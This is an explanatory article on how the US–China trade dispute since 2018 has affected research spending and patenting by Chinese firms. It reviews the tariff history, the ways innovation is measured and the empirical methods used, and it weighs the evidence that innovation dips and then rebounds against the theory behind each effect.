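# Effects of US–China trade disputes on innovation and research investment

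## What happened in the trade dispute, and how is its effect on innovation measured?

The trade dispute between the United States and China began in 2018, when the US government raised its tariffs (taxes on imports) on Chinese goods and China responded with tariffs on American goods. It has run, with pauses, through three presidential terms. The US government has also limited what American companies may sell to Chinese firms, especially advanced technology. Technology was the stated grievance from the start, so economists have asked whether the dispute changed how much companies in the two countries spend on research and how much they invent. Some find that the firms with the most at stake cut research spending, others find that they increased it, and one account holds that innovation dipped and then recovered. Much of the disagreement arises because studies cover different trade measures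 and years, and count different things as innovation.

### From the 2017 investigation to the Phase One agreement

Robert Lighthizer, then US Trade Representative, opened the case on 18 August 2017 (Office of the US Trade Representative [USTR], 2017). He acted under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the government to tax imports from a country whose practices it judges unreasonable or discriminatory and harmful to American commerce. USTR published its findings in March 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions by the Numbers* (2019), USTR objected to four practices: forcing foreign companies to hand over technology, stealing trade secrets by hacking, imposing discriminatory licensing rules, and using state money to buy American firms.

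Earlier in 2018, the US government had imposed tariffs under other laws on solar panels, washing machines, steel and aluminium from many countries. The Section 301 tariffs applied only to Chinese goods and were issued in numbered lists.

| List | Yearly imports covered | Extra tariff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $34 billion | 25% from 6 July 2018 |
| 2 | $16 billion | 25% from 23 August 2018 |
| 3 | $200 billion | 10% from September 2018, 25% from 10 May 2019 |
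| 4A | about $120 billion | 15% from 1 September 2019, 7.5% after Phase One |
| 4B | the rest of a $300 billion package | 15% planned for 15 December 2019, cancelled two days before |

List 2 extended the tariffs to semiconductors. Before finalising it, USTR (2018) checked how much "industrially significant technology" it covered, such as products tied to Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan for moving into advanced manufacturing. The larger rounds that followed added other electronics. The Congressional Research Service calculated that by September 2019 the tariffs covered about two thirds of imports from China and most of the trade in every major category except toys, mobile phones and computers. Those three were due to be taxed under List 4B, which the US government dropped on 13 December, according to the WTO Center's *Summary of the US' tariff measures applied to China (since 2018)*. The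 first phase of the dispute therefore taxed chips and many components but not finished phones or most computers.

Customs officers apply tariffs to physical goods by product code, and downloaded software has no such code. A company that sells AI software or online services therefore has little or no tariff exposure of its own, though it may buy hardware that is subject to tariffs.

China matched the American rounds as far as it could. It sells the United States more than four times what it buys, so it had fewer goods to tax, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2026) puts the trade it covered at $110 billion, against about $370 billion on the American side. Farm products took the worst of it: by autumn 2019 American soybeans faced an extra 30%. China largely spared American semiconductors, chip-making machinery and aircraft. (This matters later.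 Chinese electronics firms lost sales to American tariffs, but their own government mostly did not tax the American chips they needed.)

In January 2020 the two governments signed the Phase One agreement. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at its 2017 rate, but fell 60% short. The United States cancelled the List 4B tariffs and halved the List 4A rate, but kept its other tariffs. Any recovery by exposed Chinese firms after 2020 therefore happened with most of the tariffs still in force.

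### The 2025 escalation and the truce

The Biden administration kept the tariffs and sharply raised some of them after finishing a review in September 2024. Chinese semiconductors now carry a 50% Section 301 tariff, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026). A further chip tariff is currently set at 0% and is due to rise on 23 June 2027 to a rate that USTR has not yet announced.

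The rates of 2025 were on another scale. Back in office, President Trump used a law on national emergencies, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to add 10% to the tariff on all Chinese goods in February and another 10% in March. In April he added 34% more, China matched it, and the two sides then raised their April tariffs in turn until both stood at 125%. China also restricted exports of rare earths, metals that go into magnets, motors and weapons. In May both sides cut the April tariffs to 10%. The Congressional Research Service gives these approximate averages, which ignore exemptions and tariffs on particular sectors:

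| Date | US tariff on Chinese goods | Chinese tariff on US goods |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.7% | 8% |
| 2019 | 19% | 21% |
| March 2025 | 39% | 21% |
| April 2025, peak | 164% | 146% |
| May 2025 | 49% | 31% |
| November 2025 | 39% | 31% |
| February 2026 | 34% | 31% |
| July 2026 | 36.5% | 31% |

The drop in November 2025 followed a one-year truce that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had reached in Busan, South Korea. The drop in February 2026 happened because the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law does not authorise tariffs. The administration has since been rebuilding its tariffs under other laws (Almazora, 2026). It began with a temporary 10% tariff on imports from all countries. When that expired in July, the US Trade Representative used Section 301 to impose tariffs on 60 economies for failing to keep out goods made with forced labour, with a rate of 12.5% for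 China (USTR, 2026). The ruling did not affect the 2018 and 2019 tariffs because they were imposed under Section 301.

In November 2026 both governments extended the truce by two months. China will suspend an additional 24% tariff on American goods until 10 January 2027 and keep charging an additional 10%, according to Yicai Global's *[CIIE] China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026). On 25 November the US administration proposed a new Section 301 tariff over excess factory capacity in 14 economies. Reuters, in The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026), reported that Chinese goods would face a tariff of 20% on top of the roughly 25% left from Trump's first term, or 40% if the truce collapses. USTR will hold a public hearing on 25 January, fifteen days after the truce expires.

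### Tariffs, export controls and the Entity List

American importers pay the tariff, and Chinese exporters lose orders as a result. Jiao, Liu, Tian and Wang followed about 20,000 exporters in one city in eastern China until April 2019, and Stanford SCCEI's *How Did the 2018 U.S.-China Trade War Affect China's Exporters?* summarises their work. The exporters barely changed their prices. When the tariff raised a firm's price to American buyers by 1%, its exports to the United States fell by about 4.2% and its total sales by 0.6%. Firms sold some of the goods to Europe instead. Sales within China hardly changed, and nearly half of the managers surveyed said the main reason was that they had no domestic sales network.

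Export controls restrict what Chinese firms can buy by requiring a government licence to sell listed products or technology abroad. The US Commerce Department lists controlled products on the Commerce Control List. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that sellers need a licence to supply with controlled goods. Tariffs and export controls can affect different companies. A furniture maker may face a 25% tariff but no export controls, while a chip designer that sells only within China may lose its American suppliers even though no tariff applies to its products. Losing suppliers may not affect a firm's research in the same way as losing customers.

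The tariffs and export controls overlapped in time and often in industry, and the truce covers both. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that the United States also extended its suspension of a rule that would have applied export controls to affiliates of firms on the Entity List. Any study of tariffs has to separate their effects from those of the export controls. *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a study of publicly listed Chinese companies, does this by including four separate variables for each firm: the change in American tariffs, the change in China's retaliatory tariffs, the number of products under American export controls, and whether the US government had sanctioned the firm.

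### What researchers count as innovation

Research spending, the amount a firm reports spending on research and development in a year, is the earliest measure available and the one closest to a management decision. It includes work that fails, which patents leave out. But it doesn't show what the research produced, and firms have some discretion over what they count as research, with good reason to count more when a tax break depends on it.

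Many studies measure research intensity, which is research spending divided by sales. This ratio can mislead in a trade dispute because it rises when sales fall, even if the firm does no more research. For example, a firm that spends 5 million on research and has sales of 100 million has an intensity of 5%. If tariffs cut its sales to 80 million and its research spending stays the same, its intensity rises to 6.25%.

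Patent applications measure invention more directly. Researchers date each one by its filing day, the best available indicator of when the work was done. Counting applications gives trivial and important ideas equal weight and misses whatever firms keep secret. China's patent office accepts applications for "utility models", minor improvements that get no full examination, as well as for invention patents, so counts also depend on which type a study includes. Ma and colleagues include only invention patents. Counting grants instead of applications excludes ideas that examiners reject, but examination can take years. Citations from later patents give a rough idea of a patent's influence, but they take even longer to accumulate. By 2022, a patent from 2012 had had ten years to collect citations, compared with two for a patent from 2020.

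None of these counts shows what kind of technology a firm is working on. For that, Ma and colleagues measure patent similarity, meaning how closely the wording of two sets of patents matches. They turn each patent's abstract into a list of numbers, one for each technical term. In the standard version of the method, the weight of term $t$ in patent $p$ is

$$w_{t,p} = f_{t,p} \times \log\frac{N}{n_t}$$

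where $f_{t,p}$ is how often the term occurs in that abstract, $N$ is the number of patents and $n_t$ the number that contain the term. A word such as "device", which turns up everywhere, gets a weight near zero, and a rare technical word gets a high one. The similarity of patents $p$ and $q$ is then the cosine of the angle between their two lists,

$$\text{sim}(p,q) = \frac{\sum_t w_{t,p}\,w_{t,q}}{\lVert w_p\rVert\,\lVert w_q\rVert}$$

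which is 0 if they share no terms and 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions. For Chinese patents the calculation runs on English translations of the abstracts, so a translator's habits can affect it a little, and it will miss two patents that describe the same thing in different words.

A fall in similarity to American patents does not necessarily mean a fall in quality. Ma and colleagues give the example of DJI, the Chinese drone maker, which moved research away from hobby drones for American consumers and toward crop-spraying and business drones for Asia, Latin America and Europe. Patents on crop-spraying drones will be less similar to American patents, but they may be just as good.

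All the patent measures lag, because a project takes months or years to yield something worth filing and patent offices in both countries normally publish an application 18 months after filing. Some of the applications filed in late 2018 therefore came out of budgets set before the first tariff. An application from December 2019 may not appear until the middle of 2021, so a researcher who downloaded the data in early 2021 would see a false collapse in recent filings. Ma and colleagues guard against this by ending their analysis in 2021 while using Chinese patent records that run to 2023. There is almost no patent evidence on the 2025 escalation because applications from April 2025 began to reach the public record only around October 2026.

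### Tariff exposure

Two Chinese firms in the same industry can face very different tariffs, and economists exploit the difference. They give each firm a tariff exposure, the average tariff it faces, weighted by what it traded before the dispute. For the change in exposure of firm $i$,

$$E_i = \sum_p s_{ip}\,\Delta\tau_p$$

where $s_{ip}$ is the share of product $p$ in the firm's earlier exports to the United States and $\Delta\tau_p$ is the rise in that product's tariff, in percentage points. A firm that sent 60% of its US exports in a product whose tariff rose by 25 points, and 40% in an untaxed product, has an exposure of $0.6 \times 25 + 0.4 \times 0 = 15$ points.

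The weights have to come from before the dispute because firms react to tariffs. If this firm had avoided the tax by moving most of its business into the untaxed product by 2020, weights from 2020 would make it look barely affected, even though the tariff had changed most of its business. But older weights can be out of date. The Chinese customs records that Ma and colleagues use stop in 2016, so a firm that started exporting in 2017 has no measured exposure.

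With weights like those in the example, a firm that sells 2% of its output to the United States can have the same 15-point exposure as one that sells 80%, unless the researcher accounts for how much the American market matters to each. A parts supplier that sells only to Chinese exporters has an exposure of zero, even if it loses many orders because its customers lose theirs.

### Comparing exposed firms with the rest

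A drop in patent filings by exposed firms after 2018 would not be enough to show that the tariffs reduced innovation, because credit and subsidies were also changing and the pandemic soon followed. Researchers usually address this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. Suppose annual patent applications rose from 100 to 120 at highly exposed firms and from 100 to 140 at firms with little exposure. The estimated effect is $(120-100)-(140-100) = -20$, which means the highly exposed firms filed 20 fewer applications a year than they would have without the tariffs. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have grown by the same amount without the tariffs.

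Notice that the exposed firms in this example filed *more* patents than before. The estimate is negative all the same, because it is relative. Suppose further that the Chinese government had answered the tariffs with research subsidies for everyone, and that these added 15 applications to both groups. The dispute would have caused those 15, and the subtraction would remove them. Written as a regression with exposure as a matter of degree, the problem looks like this:

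$$\Delta y_i = \alpha + \beta E_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta y_i$ is the change in a firm's patenting or research spending, $\alpha$ is the change common to all firms, $\beta$ is the effect of one more point of exposure, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the effect of other differences between firms. The data can't show how much of $\alpha$ the dispute caused. To estimate the effect on the whole country from $\beta$, economists have to add a model of the economy and accept its assumptions.

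Firms also affect each other. If engineers leave an exposed company for an unexposed one, the gap in innovation between the two companies grows by more than the country's overall loss. If the exposed company's troubles also reduce innovation at its unexposed suppliers, the gap understates the harm.

Timing needs its own treatment. Ma and colleagues' main comparison sets the average of 2018–2021 against the average of 2014–2017, and in a comparison of that kind a dip in 2019 and a rebound in 2021 could cancel out. An event study makes the estimate separately for each year before and after the shock:

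$$y_{it} = a_i + d_t + \sum_{k \neq 2017} \beta_k\, E_i\, \mathbf{1}[t=k] + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The term $a_i$ accounts for each firm's usual level of patenting, and $d_t$ accounts for changes common to all firms in a given year. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[t=k]$ is 1 in year $k$ and 0 otherwise, so each $\beta_k$ measures how the relationship between patenting and exposure in that year differs from 2017. If the values for 2014 to 2016 are near zero, patenting at more and less exposed firms was following similar trends before the tariffs, which makes the comparison more believable. If the trends already differed, the later values may only reflect that earlier difference. If the pandemic affected exporters differently from firms that sell at home, the 2020 estimate still mixes that difference with the effect of the tariffs.

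An innovation dip followed by a rebound would appear in an event study as values that turn negative after 2018 and then climb back toward zero. The climb could mean that the exposed firms caught up with the others or that the others slowed down.

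## What exactly is the claim that innovation dips and then rebounds?

In its strongest form, the claim is that a trade conflict makes exposed firms innovate less for a year or two, and then more than they would have without it. Firms first lose sales or suppliers and cut back on research. Later, because they can no longer rely on foreign customers and technology, they invest more in developing their own technology. The claim is about the same firms throughout, so evidence that some firms innovated less while others innovated more would not support it.

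### Who makes the claim

Early in the dispute, commentators suggested that it might slow innovation or speed it up, but they treated these as alternatives rather than successive stages. Segal's *Impact of the Increasingly Contentious U.S.-China Relationship on Technological Development and Innovation* is part of an online exchange whose other entries date from late 2018. He feared a loss of openness, since American science depends partly on foreign talent and China has absorbed a great deal of foreign investment and technology. But he also thought that rivalry might speed up development, and that it was too early to know which effect would be larger.

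Possible cuts to patent subsidies were another reason to expect a dip. Zhou, in *Trade war could hit China's innovation powerhouse plans*, quoted Catherine Zheng, a Hong Kong patent lawyer who worried that local governments would cut their subsidies for patent filing if the economy slowed. A resulting dip in applications would not necessarily mean fewer inventions.

Some evidence that firms are forced to innovate comes from an older kind of trade measure. *Forced to innovate?*, by Huang, Jia and Ge, found that Chinese exporters patented more after facing American anti-dumping sanctions, which are penalties on imports that the US government judges to be unfairly cheap. But these sanctions apply to particular products, so a firm may still have other goods to sell to American customers, whereas the 2018–2019 tariffs covered most categories of trade.

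Yu, Wang and Zhang give the clearest published version of the whole sequence in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*. They argue that export controls reduce innovation in the short run and force Chinese firms to do more of their own research in the long run. Their main sample covers publicly traded Chinese companies from 2010 to 2017, so it ends before the first Section 301 tariff. They count a company as affected if it imported the same products that Chinese organisations on the Entity List had imported from the United States in the year they were listed. By this definition, 64% of their observations are affected, including many companies that American suppliers could still legally serve.

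| Time after a company became affected | Invention patent applications per year | Research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Same year | not estimated | −11% |
| 1 year | −11.2 | −3% (unclear) |
| 2 years | −6.5 | +5% (unclear) |
| 3 years | −3.1 (unclear) | +10% |
| 4 years | −6.1 (unclear) | not estimated |

The entries marked "unclear" are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Research spending dips and then rebounds, but patents don't rebound. The patent estimate after four years is about as low as the one after two, and it is marked "unclear" only because its margin of error is wider. The first-year loss in patent applications is large compared with the sample average of 41, but it shrank to about 10% and was only weakly significant when the researchers used logarithms, which measure proportional changes.

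The long-run estimates could also suggest a recovery that didn't happen. A company counted as unaffected in 2012 may have become affected by 2015, when the researchers measure its patents. That would make the two groups more alike and could pull the later estimates toward zero. Yu and colleagues extended their data to 2020, using a rougher definition that treats whole industries as affected, and again found a loss of about 11 patents. But that is one average for the whole period, so it can't show whether patenting rebounded.

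Liu and Li (2023), in *美国对华出口管制与中国企业创新* ("US export controls on China and innovation by Chinese firms"), cover the right years, following publicly traded manufacturers from 2013 to 2021. They measured the pressure on each industry by the share of its firms on the Entity List. In 2018, patent applications in the more heavily targeted industries had not yet diverged from those in other industries. They then fell behind, and the gap narrowed clearly in 2020 and 2021. Research intensity rose immediately in 2018 and kept rising. The patent loss therefore faded within the period but did not turn into a gain. Liu and Li submitted their paper in September 2022, when many applications from 2021 were still unpublished. Unless they updated the data afterwards, missing filings may have distorted the 2021 estimate.

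*西风凛冽，东风何往* (Lü, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that the tariffs themselves reduced both research and innovation output at Chinese firms, which is evidence for a dip but not for a rebound.

Nobody appears to have tested for both the dip and the rebound in AI or semiconductor patents. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, traced AI patents in both countries up to 2023 and found rapid growth, but a national total can grow while exposed firms fall behind. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) is more relevant because it covers technologies that the US government had restricted. American applicants reduced their filings in China by 12% to 40% in those fields, compared with unrestricted ones. The study compares filings before and after the restrictions, which can reveal a drop but not a later recovery.

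### A U-shape over severity

*Technological innovation under trade disputes* (Hu, Xia and Xie, 2023) reports that radical innovation, meaning inventions that break with existing technology, was lower under moderate trade disputes than under mild or severe ones. This is a U-shape across the severity of disputes, not over time. The study uses data on publicly traded Chinese companies from 2007 to 2020. Its fixed-effects model removes permanent differences between companies, so the estimates come from changes within each company. Research intensity rose with trade disputes.

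As disputes went from mild to moderate, companies spent a larger share of their sales on research and produced fewer radical inventions. They may have turned to safer projects, or the share may have risen only because their sales fell.

A simple formula shows why this U-shape does not imply a rebound. Let $D$ be the severity of the conflict and $y$ the amount of innovation:

$$y = 5 - 4D + D^2$$

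With no conflict, innovation is 5. It falls to 2 at $D = 1$ and to its lowest point, 1, at $D = 2$, then climbs back to 2 at $D = 3$ and 5 at $D = 4$. If a firm faces no conflict in 2017 and $D = 1$ in every year from 2018, its innovation drops from 5 to 2 and stays there, because the formula doesn't depend on time. It would return to 5 only if the conflict ended or worsened to $D = 4$.

For Chinese exporters, the 2018–2019 tariffs were closer to this steady case than to constant escalation. Most of the tariffs stayed in force after the Phase One agreement, so a U-shaped relationship between severity and innovation gives no reason to expect a recovery in 2021.

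Innovation can also follow a U-shape over time without following one over severity. Suppose each unit of conflict lowers a firm's innovation by 2 units in the first year, 1 in the second and none in the third. At $D = 1$, the firm's innovation falls from 5 to 3, then rises to 4 and returns to 5. But more conflict never raises innovation in any year, so there is no U-shape over severity.

The two can be hard to tell apart in real data. If disputes were most severe in 2018–2020, the last three years of Hu and colleagues' sample, the rising side of their curve would come largely from those years. Anything else that raised radical innovation at the time, such as new subsidies, could then look like an effect of severe conflict. Their abstract does not give the severity at which the curve turns, so readers cannot tell from it which side the 2018 tariffs fall on. The answer would also depend on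 how severity is measured. *Trade Frictions and Technological Innovation* (Song, Chen and Wen, 2023), for instance, counts anti-dumping cases against each country, and that count can stay low while a single tariff round hits thousands of products.

Loose wording adds to the confusion. Cheng and Luo (2023), in *Has Manufacturing Agglomeration Facilitated City Innovation?*, say that the clustering of factories in Chinese cities first inhibits innovation and then promotes it. "First" and "then" refer to rising levels of clustering, but a reader could easily take them to mean years. A third kind of U-shape appears in You, Yu and Lü's *失之东隅，收之桑榆*, a study of the Entity List from 2004 to 2021. Listing seemed to lower patent quality at firms with few patents, raise it at firms with more, and raise it less at firms with the most. This "approximate U" compares firms with different patent holdings,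 so it does not show whether any one firm recovered.

Hu and colleagues also found that the curve depends on competition. In industries where a few companies dominate, the U becomes flatter, and with enough concentration it turns upside down. A regression can represent this by letting concentration $C$ change the curvature:

$$y = \alpha + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 D^2 + \gamma_1 DC + \gamma_2 D^2C$$

The coefficient on $D^2$ is now $\beta_2 + \gamma_2 C$. If $\beta_2 = 1$ and $\gamma_2 = -2$, for example, the coefficient is 1 in a highly competitive industry with $C = 0$, which gives a U. It falls to zero at $C = 0.5$ and reaches −1 at $C = 1$, where the curve is an inverted U. Radical innovation is then highest at moderate levels of conflict and lower when conflict is severe. The same escalation could therefore raise innovation in a highly competitive industry and lower it in one with a few dominant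 firms.

### Testing for a U-shape

Researchers usually look for a U-shape by adding a squared term to a regression and checking whether its coefficient is positive and statistically significant:

$$y = \alpha + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 D^2$$

This shows that the curve bends upward, but not that innovation rises at any observed level of conflict. The curve turns at $D^* = -\beta_1/(2\beta_2)$, which may lie above every level in the data. With the earlier formula, a researcher who observed only values of $D$ from 0 to 1.9 would find a strong squared term, even though innovation falls over that whole range.

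A proper test therefore requires the slope, $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 D$, to be reliably negative at the mildest conflict observed and reliably positive at the most severe. Suppose the most severe conflict in the data is $D = 2.2$. The slope there is $-4 + 2 \times 2.2 = 0.4$, and if its margin of error is plus or minus 1, the data do not establish a rise. The researcher should also report a margin of error for the turning point and check that enough firms lie on each side of it.

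A regression with a squared term can show a rebound that didn't happen, because it fits a parabola to the data. If innovation falls steeply under mild conflict and then levels off, the best-fitting parabola may turn upward at the end even though innovation never does. One safeguard is to fit a separate straight line on each side of the suspected turning point and require the first to slope down and the second to slope up.

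A U-shape over time needs a different test, based on event-study estimates for each year. The estimates must show that exposed firms fell behind and that a later estimate is reliably higher than the estimate at the low point. A significant loss followed by an insignificant one is not enough. In Yu and colleagues' results, the patent estimate after four years is 5 higher than the estimate after one year, but the standard error of that difference (the typical size of its chance error) is about 6 if the two estimates are independent. The swing in research spending, from 11% below to 10% above, is about three times its standard error on the same assumption, so it is much harder to attribute to chance.

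Choosing the low point after seeing the results also biases the comparison toward finding a rebound. Every yearly estimate contains some chance error, and the lowest of several is likely to be low partly because of that error. The next estimate therefore tends to be higher even if nothing has changed. Researchers can avoid this bias by deciding in advance which years to compare.

### Three meanings of "rebound"

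"Rebound" can mean that exposed firms stop falling behind, that they catch up, or that they end up innovating more than they would have without the conflict. The hypothetical figures below show yearly patent applications in each case.

| Year | Less exposed firms | Exposed firms stop falling behind | Exposed firms catch up | Exposed firms end higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
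| 2018 | 110 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 2019 | 120 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 2020 | 130 | 115 | 120 | 125 |
| 2021 | 140 | 125 | 140 | 150 |

In all three cases, the exposed firms file more patent applications after 2019, so their own totals cannot show which kind of rebound took place. Returning to the old rate also does not make up for the applications lost earlier. Over the four years from 2018, the firms that catch up still file 30 fewer applications than the less exposed firms, and even those that end at a higher rate file 15 fewer.

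To show that exposed firms have stopped falling behind, a researcher needs yearly data on both groups for at least two years after the low point. If the gap stays at 15, as in the table, the exposed firms are growing again but have not begun to catch up.

Showing that the more exposed firms caught up requires a longer series with complete patent filings, and estimates precise enough to rule out a gap that matters. An estimate of zero with a margin of error of 20 applications would not rule one out. It also requires evidence that the less exposed firms did not slow down. Liu and Li found that the gap narrowed, but over only two years and during the pandemic.

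The hardest claim to test is that firms end up innovating more than they would have without the dispute. Firms more exposed to the dispute can overtake less exposed ones while both innovate less than they would have otherwise. A comparison of firms within China would miss this, as well as the effect of subsidies that go to every firm. Researchers would need to compare Chinese firms with similar firms in countries outside the dispute, or use an economic model to estimate what Chinese firms would have done without it. If the claim is also that inventions get better, researchers would need to wait several years for the patents to collect citations.

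## Why might a trade conflict lower innovation, raise it, or do one after the other?

A tariff affects a firm's research only indirectly, by changing what the firm can earn from a new product, what the research costs, or how much money is left to pay for it. Some of these changes lower innovation and others raise it. Innovation in the same firm can fall and then recover only if the harmful changes act first and the helpful ones later outweigh them.

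### Losing customers

Developing a product costs about the same whether a firm sells a thousand units or a million. A firm that loses customers has fewer sales to cover that cost, so some projects are no longer worth doing. Economists call this the market-size effect.

The effect of market size on innovation is hard to test, because good products also create large markets. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by studying American medicines, whose markets grow and shrink as the population ages. When the baby boomers reached middle age, drugs for the young lost customers and drugs for the middle-aged gained them. Acemoglu and Linn estimated that a 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. A 1% rise in the potential market also went with a rise of about 4% in the actual market, so innovation grew roughly in proportion to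 the actual market.

In their model, firms keep starting research until the expected profit only just covers the cost. This gives

$$n = \delta\pi - r$$

where $n$ is the rate of new inventions, $\delta$ is the rate of invention that each dollar of research buys, $\pi$ is the yearly profit from owning the best product, and $r$ is the interest rate. The profit is proportional to the size of the market. If the market shrinks unexpectedly, research drops at once to its new level and stays there until the market changes again. The market-size effect alone therefore produces a dip with no rebound.

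Patents respond more slowly than research budgets. *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2022) studied how French manufacturers reacted when demand rose or fell in the countries they exported to. Sales and employment changed immediately, but patents changed only two to five years later. Across French manufacturing, a 1% change in export demand changed the number of new patented inventions by about 0.8%. The whole patent response came from firms with above-median productivity, although demand changed less productive firms' sales just as much.

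If Chinese firms have the same lag as French firms, American orders lost in 2018 and 2019 would reduce patents mainly between 2020 and 2024, when a rebound is supposed to be under way. The French results also suggest that the most productive Chinese firms should have cut back most, but Ma and colleagues found that less productive firms lost more patents. One possible reason is that a foreign slump hurts everyone who sells in that country, while the American tariffs hurt only Chinese sellers. Less productive Chinese exporters had to compete with Vietnamese and Mexican rivals that paid no such tariff.

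### Uncertainty and the value of waiting

Firms also have to guess how long a tariff will last. Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, explained why this uncertainty can stop even profitable investment. If a firm can't recover the money it invests, it may give up earlier returns to wait for more information.

Suppose a project costs 10 million and will earn 20 million if a tariff is lifted next year or 4 million if the tariff stays, with both equally likely. Expected earnings are 12 million, so starting now yields an expected profit of 2 million. A firm that waits a year can drop the project if the tariff stays, so it has an even chance of making 10 million or nothing. Its expected profit is 5 million, less the cost of the delay. *The Value of Waiting to Invest (1982)* makes the same point against the usual rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs,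 and its simulations show that the value of waiting can be considerable.

Uncertainty by itself makes investment in factories and machines dip and then rebound, because firms postpone projects while they are unsure and restart them when they know more. This can happen without any firm changing its strategy, and the rebound only makes up for the delay.

In *Uncertainty and the Dynamics of R&D*, Bloom (2007) argues that uncertainty affects research spending differently from other investment. At least half of research spending usually goes on the salaries of scientists and engineers, who take their knowledge with them when they leave, so shrinking a research team and rebuilding it is expensive. In Bloom's simulations, a firm changes its research spending only when that spending is far from the ideal level, and uncertainty makes the firm tolerate an even larger gap. A firm that wants to expand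 its research then spends less than it otherwise would, while one that wants to cut its research spends more because it delays the cut.

An exporter that has just lost American customers probably wants to cut research spending, but uncertainty might lead it to keep its researchers through 2018 and 2019, until the Phase One agreement showed that most of the tariffs were staying. Its research would then hold up at first and fall later, rather than dip and rebound. This depends on what it costs to change research spending, and Bloom had little evidence on that. If small changes are cheap and only large, sudden ones are expensive, uncertainty has almost no effect.

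Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, argue that uncertainty can increase research when research can resolve it. A drug company can find out whether a medicine works only by running a trial, which it can stop if the early results are bad. The more uncertain the outcome, the more the company gains from being able to find out and stop. But a firm will learn what Washington decides about tariffs whether or not it does any research, and for that kind of uncertainty their model also predicts delay.

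Chinese firms cut research when trade policy became less predictable. Benguria, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Anxiety or Pain?*, found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's uncertainty about trade policy went with 2.7% less research spending. That fits Bloom's theory if most of these firms had been planning to expand their research. Tariffs raised uncertainty most at smaller firms, and less at exporters that sold to many countries.

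### Money, parts and foreign knowledge

Lost sales also reduce the profits that pay for research. Borrowing is a poor substitute because a bank can't repossess an engineer's knowledge the way it can a machine. Hall and Lerner's review, *The Financing of R&D and Innovation* (2009), concluded that outside money is expensive for small, new innovative firms. The evidence for large firms is mixed, but they seem to prefer to fund research themselves.

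A shortage of money can harm innovation even after the shortage ends. Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2012), in *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment*, followed 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004. Firms with easy access to credit did more research in bad times, perhaps because their engineers had fewer orders to work on. Firms with tight credit cut research sharply in recessions and did not raise it by as much when business improved. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2024), in *Research and/or Development?*, found that US companies that had to refinance during the 2008 financial crisis made large cuts, mostly in basic and applied research. The effect appeared three years later in patents weighted by citations.

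China's retaliatory tariffs could also make research more expensive by raising the price of American parts and laboratory equipment. Costs should rise once firms use up the stock they bought before the tariffs. Firms could avoid the tariffs by buying Chinese equipment, but it may be worse. More expensive parts may not reduce innovation, however. Zhang's *Knowledge Spillovers, Market Power and Innovation under Trade Shocks* cites a 2016 study by Liu and Qiu in which *lower* Chinese tariffs on inputs sometimes reduced innovation. Perhaps the lower tariffs let firms buy what they would otherwise have developed. If so, more expensive imports could push firms to develop it again.

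Firms also learn from foreign machines, suppliers and demanding customers, and they lose this knowledge only gradually when trade stops. Bloom's simulations assume that a firm's stock of knowledge loses 15% of its value each year. At that rate, a firm cut off from foreign technology would have 85% of what it had learned from abroad after one year, but only 52% after four. (It might replace some of this with its own research or with ideas from other Chinese firms.) Losing access to foreign knowledge therefore does most of its harm in the years when the firm is supposed to be recovering.

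### Escaping competition

Competition can make firms innovate more or less. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) explains why with a model in which each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. A leader earns a profit of $\pi$ and a laggard earns nothing. Two level firms each earn between nothing, if they compete fiercely, and half of $\pi$, if they avoid undercutting each other.

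When competition is fierce, a level firm has a lot to gain by getting ahead. This is the escape-competition effect. For a laggard the same competition is discouraging, because catching up only brings it level with a rival that will undercut it. Aghion and colleagues call this the Schumpeterian effect, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. The two rates of innovation are

$$n_0 = \sqrt{h^2 + 2\Delta\pi} - h \qquad\text{and}\qquad n_{-1} = \sqrt{h^2 + n_0^2 + 2\pi} - h - n_0$$

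where $n_0$ is the rate for a level firm, $n_{-1}$ is the rate for a laggard, and $h$ is the rate at which a laggard catches up just by copying. Competition, $\Delta$, is the share of a leader's profit that a level firm would gain by moving ahead. It runs from 0.5, when level firms collude fully, to 1, when they don't collude at all. The table works out the results for invented values, $h = 0.3$ and $\pi = 0.5$.

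| Competition ($\Delta$) | Level firm's rate | Laggard's rate | Share of industries that are level | Total innovation, including copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.785 |
| 0.725 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.804 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.790 |

As competition increases, firms level with their rivals innovate faster, and firms that are behind innovate more slowly. One of the level firms also takes the lead sooner, so more industries end up with a laggard that has less incentive to innovate. Total innovation rises at first and then falls, forming an inverted U. The curve is shallow with the values used here, and with other values it only rises or only falls.

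Aghion and colleagues tested the model with patents from 311 British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition by profit margins, with thin margins meaning strong competition. Patenting was highest where margins averaged about 5%, close to the middle of the sample. They found the same pattern when they used privatisations, antitrust rulings and the European single market as outside causes of changes in competition. The rise and fall in patenting was steeper in industries where firms had similar levels of technology.

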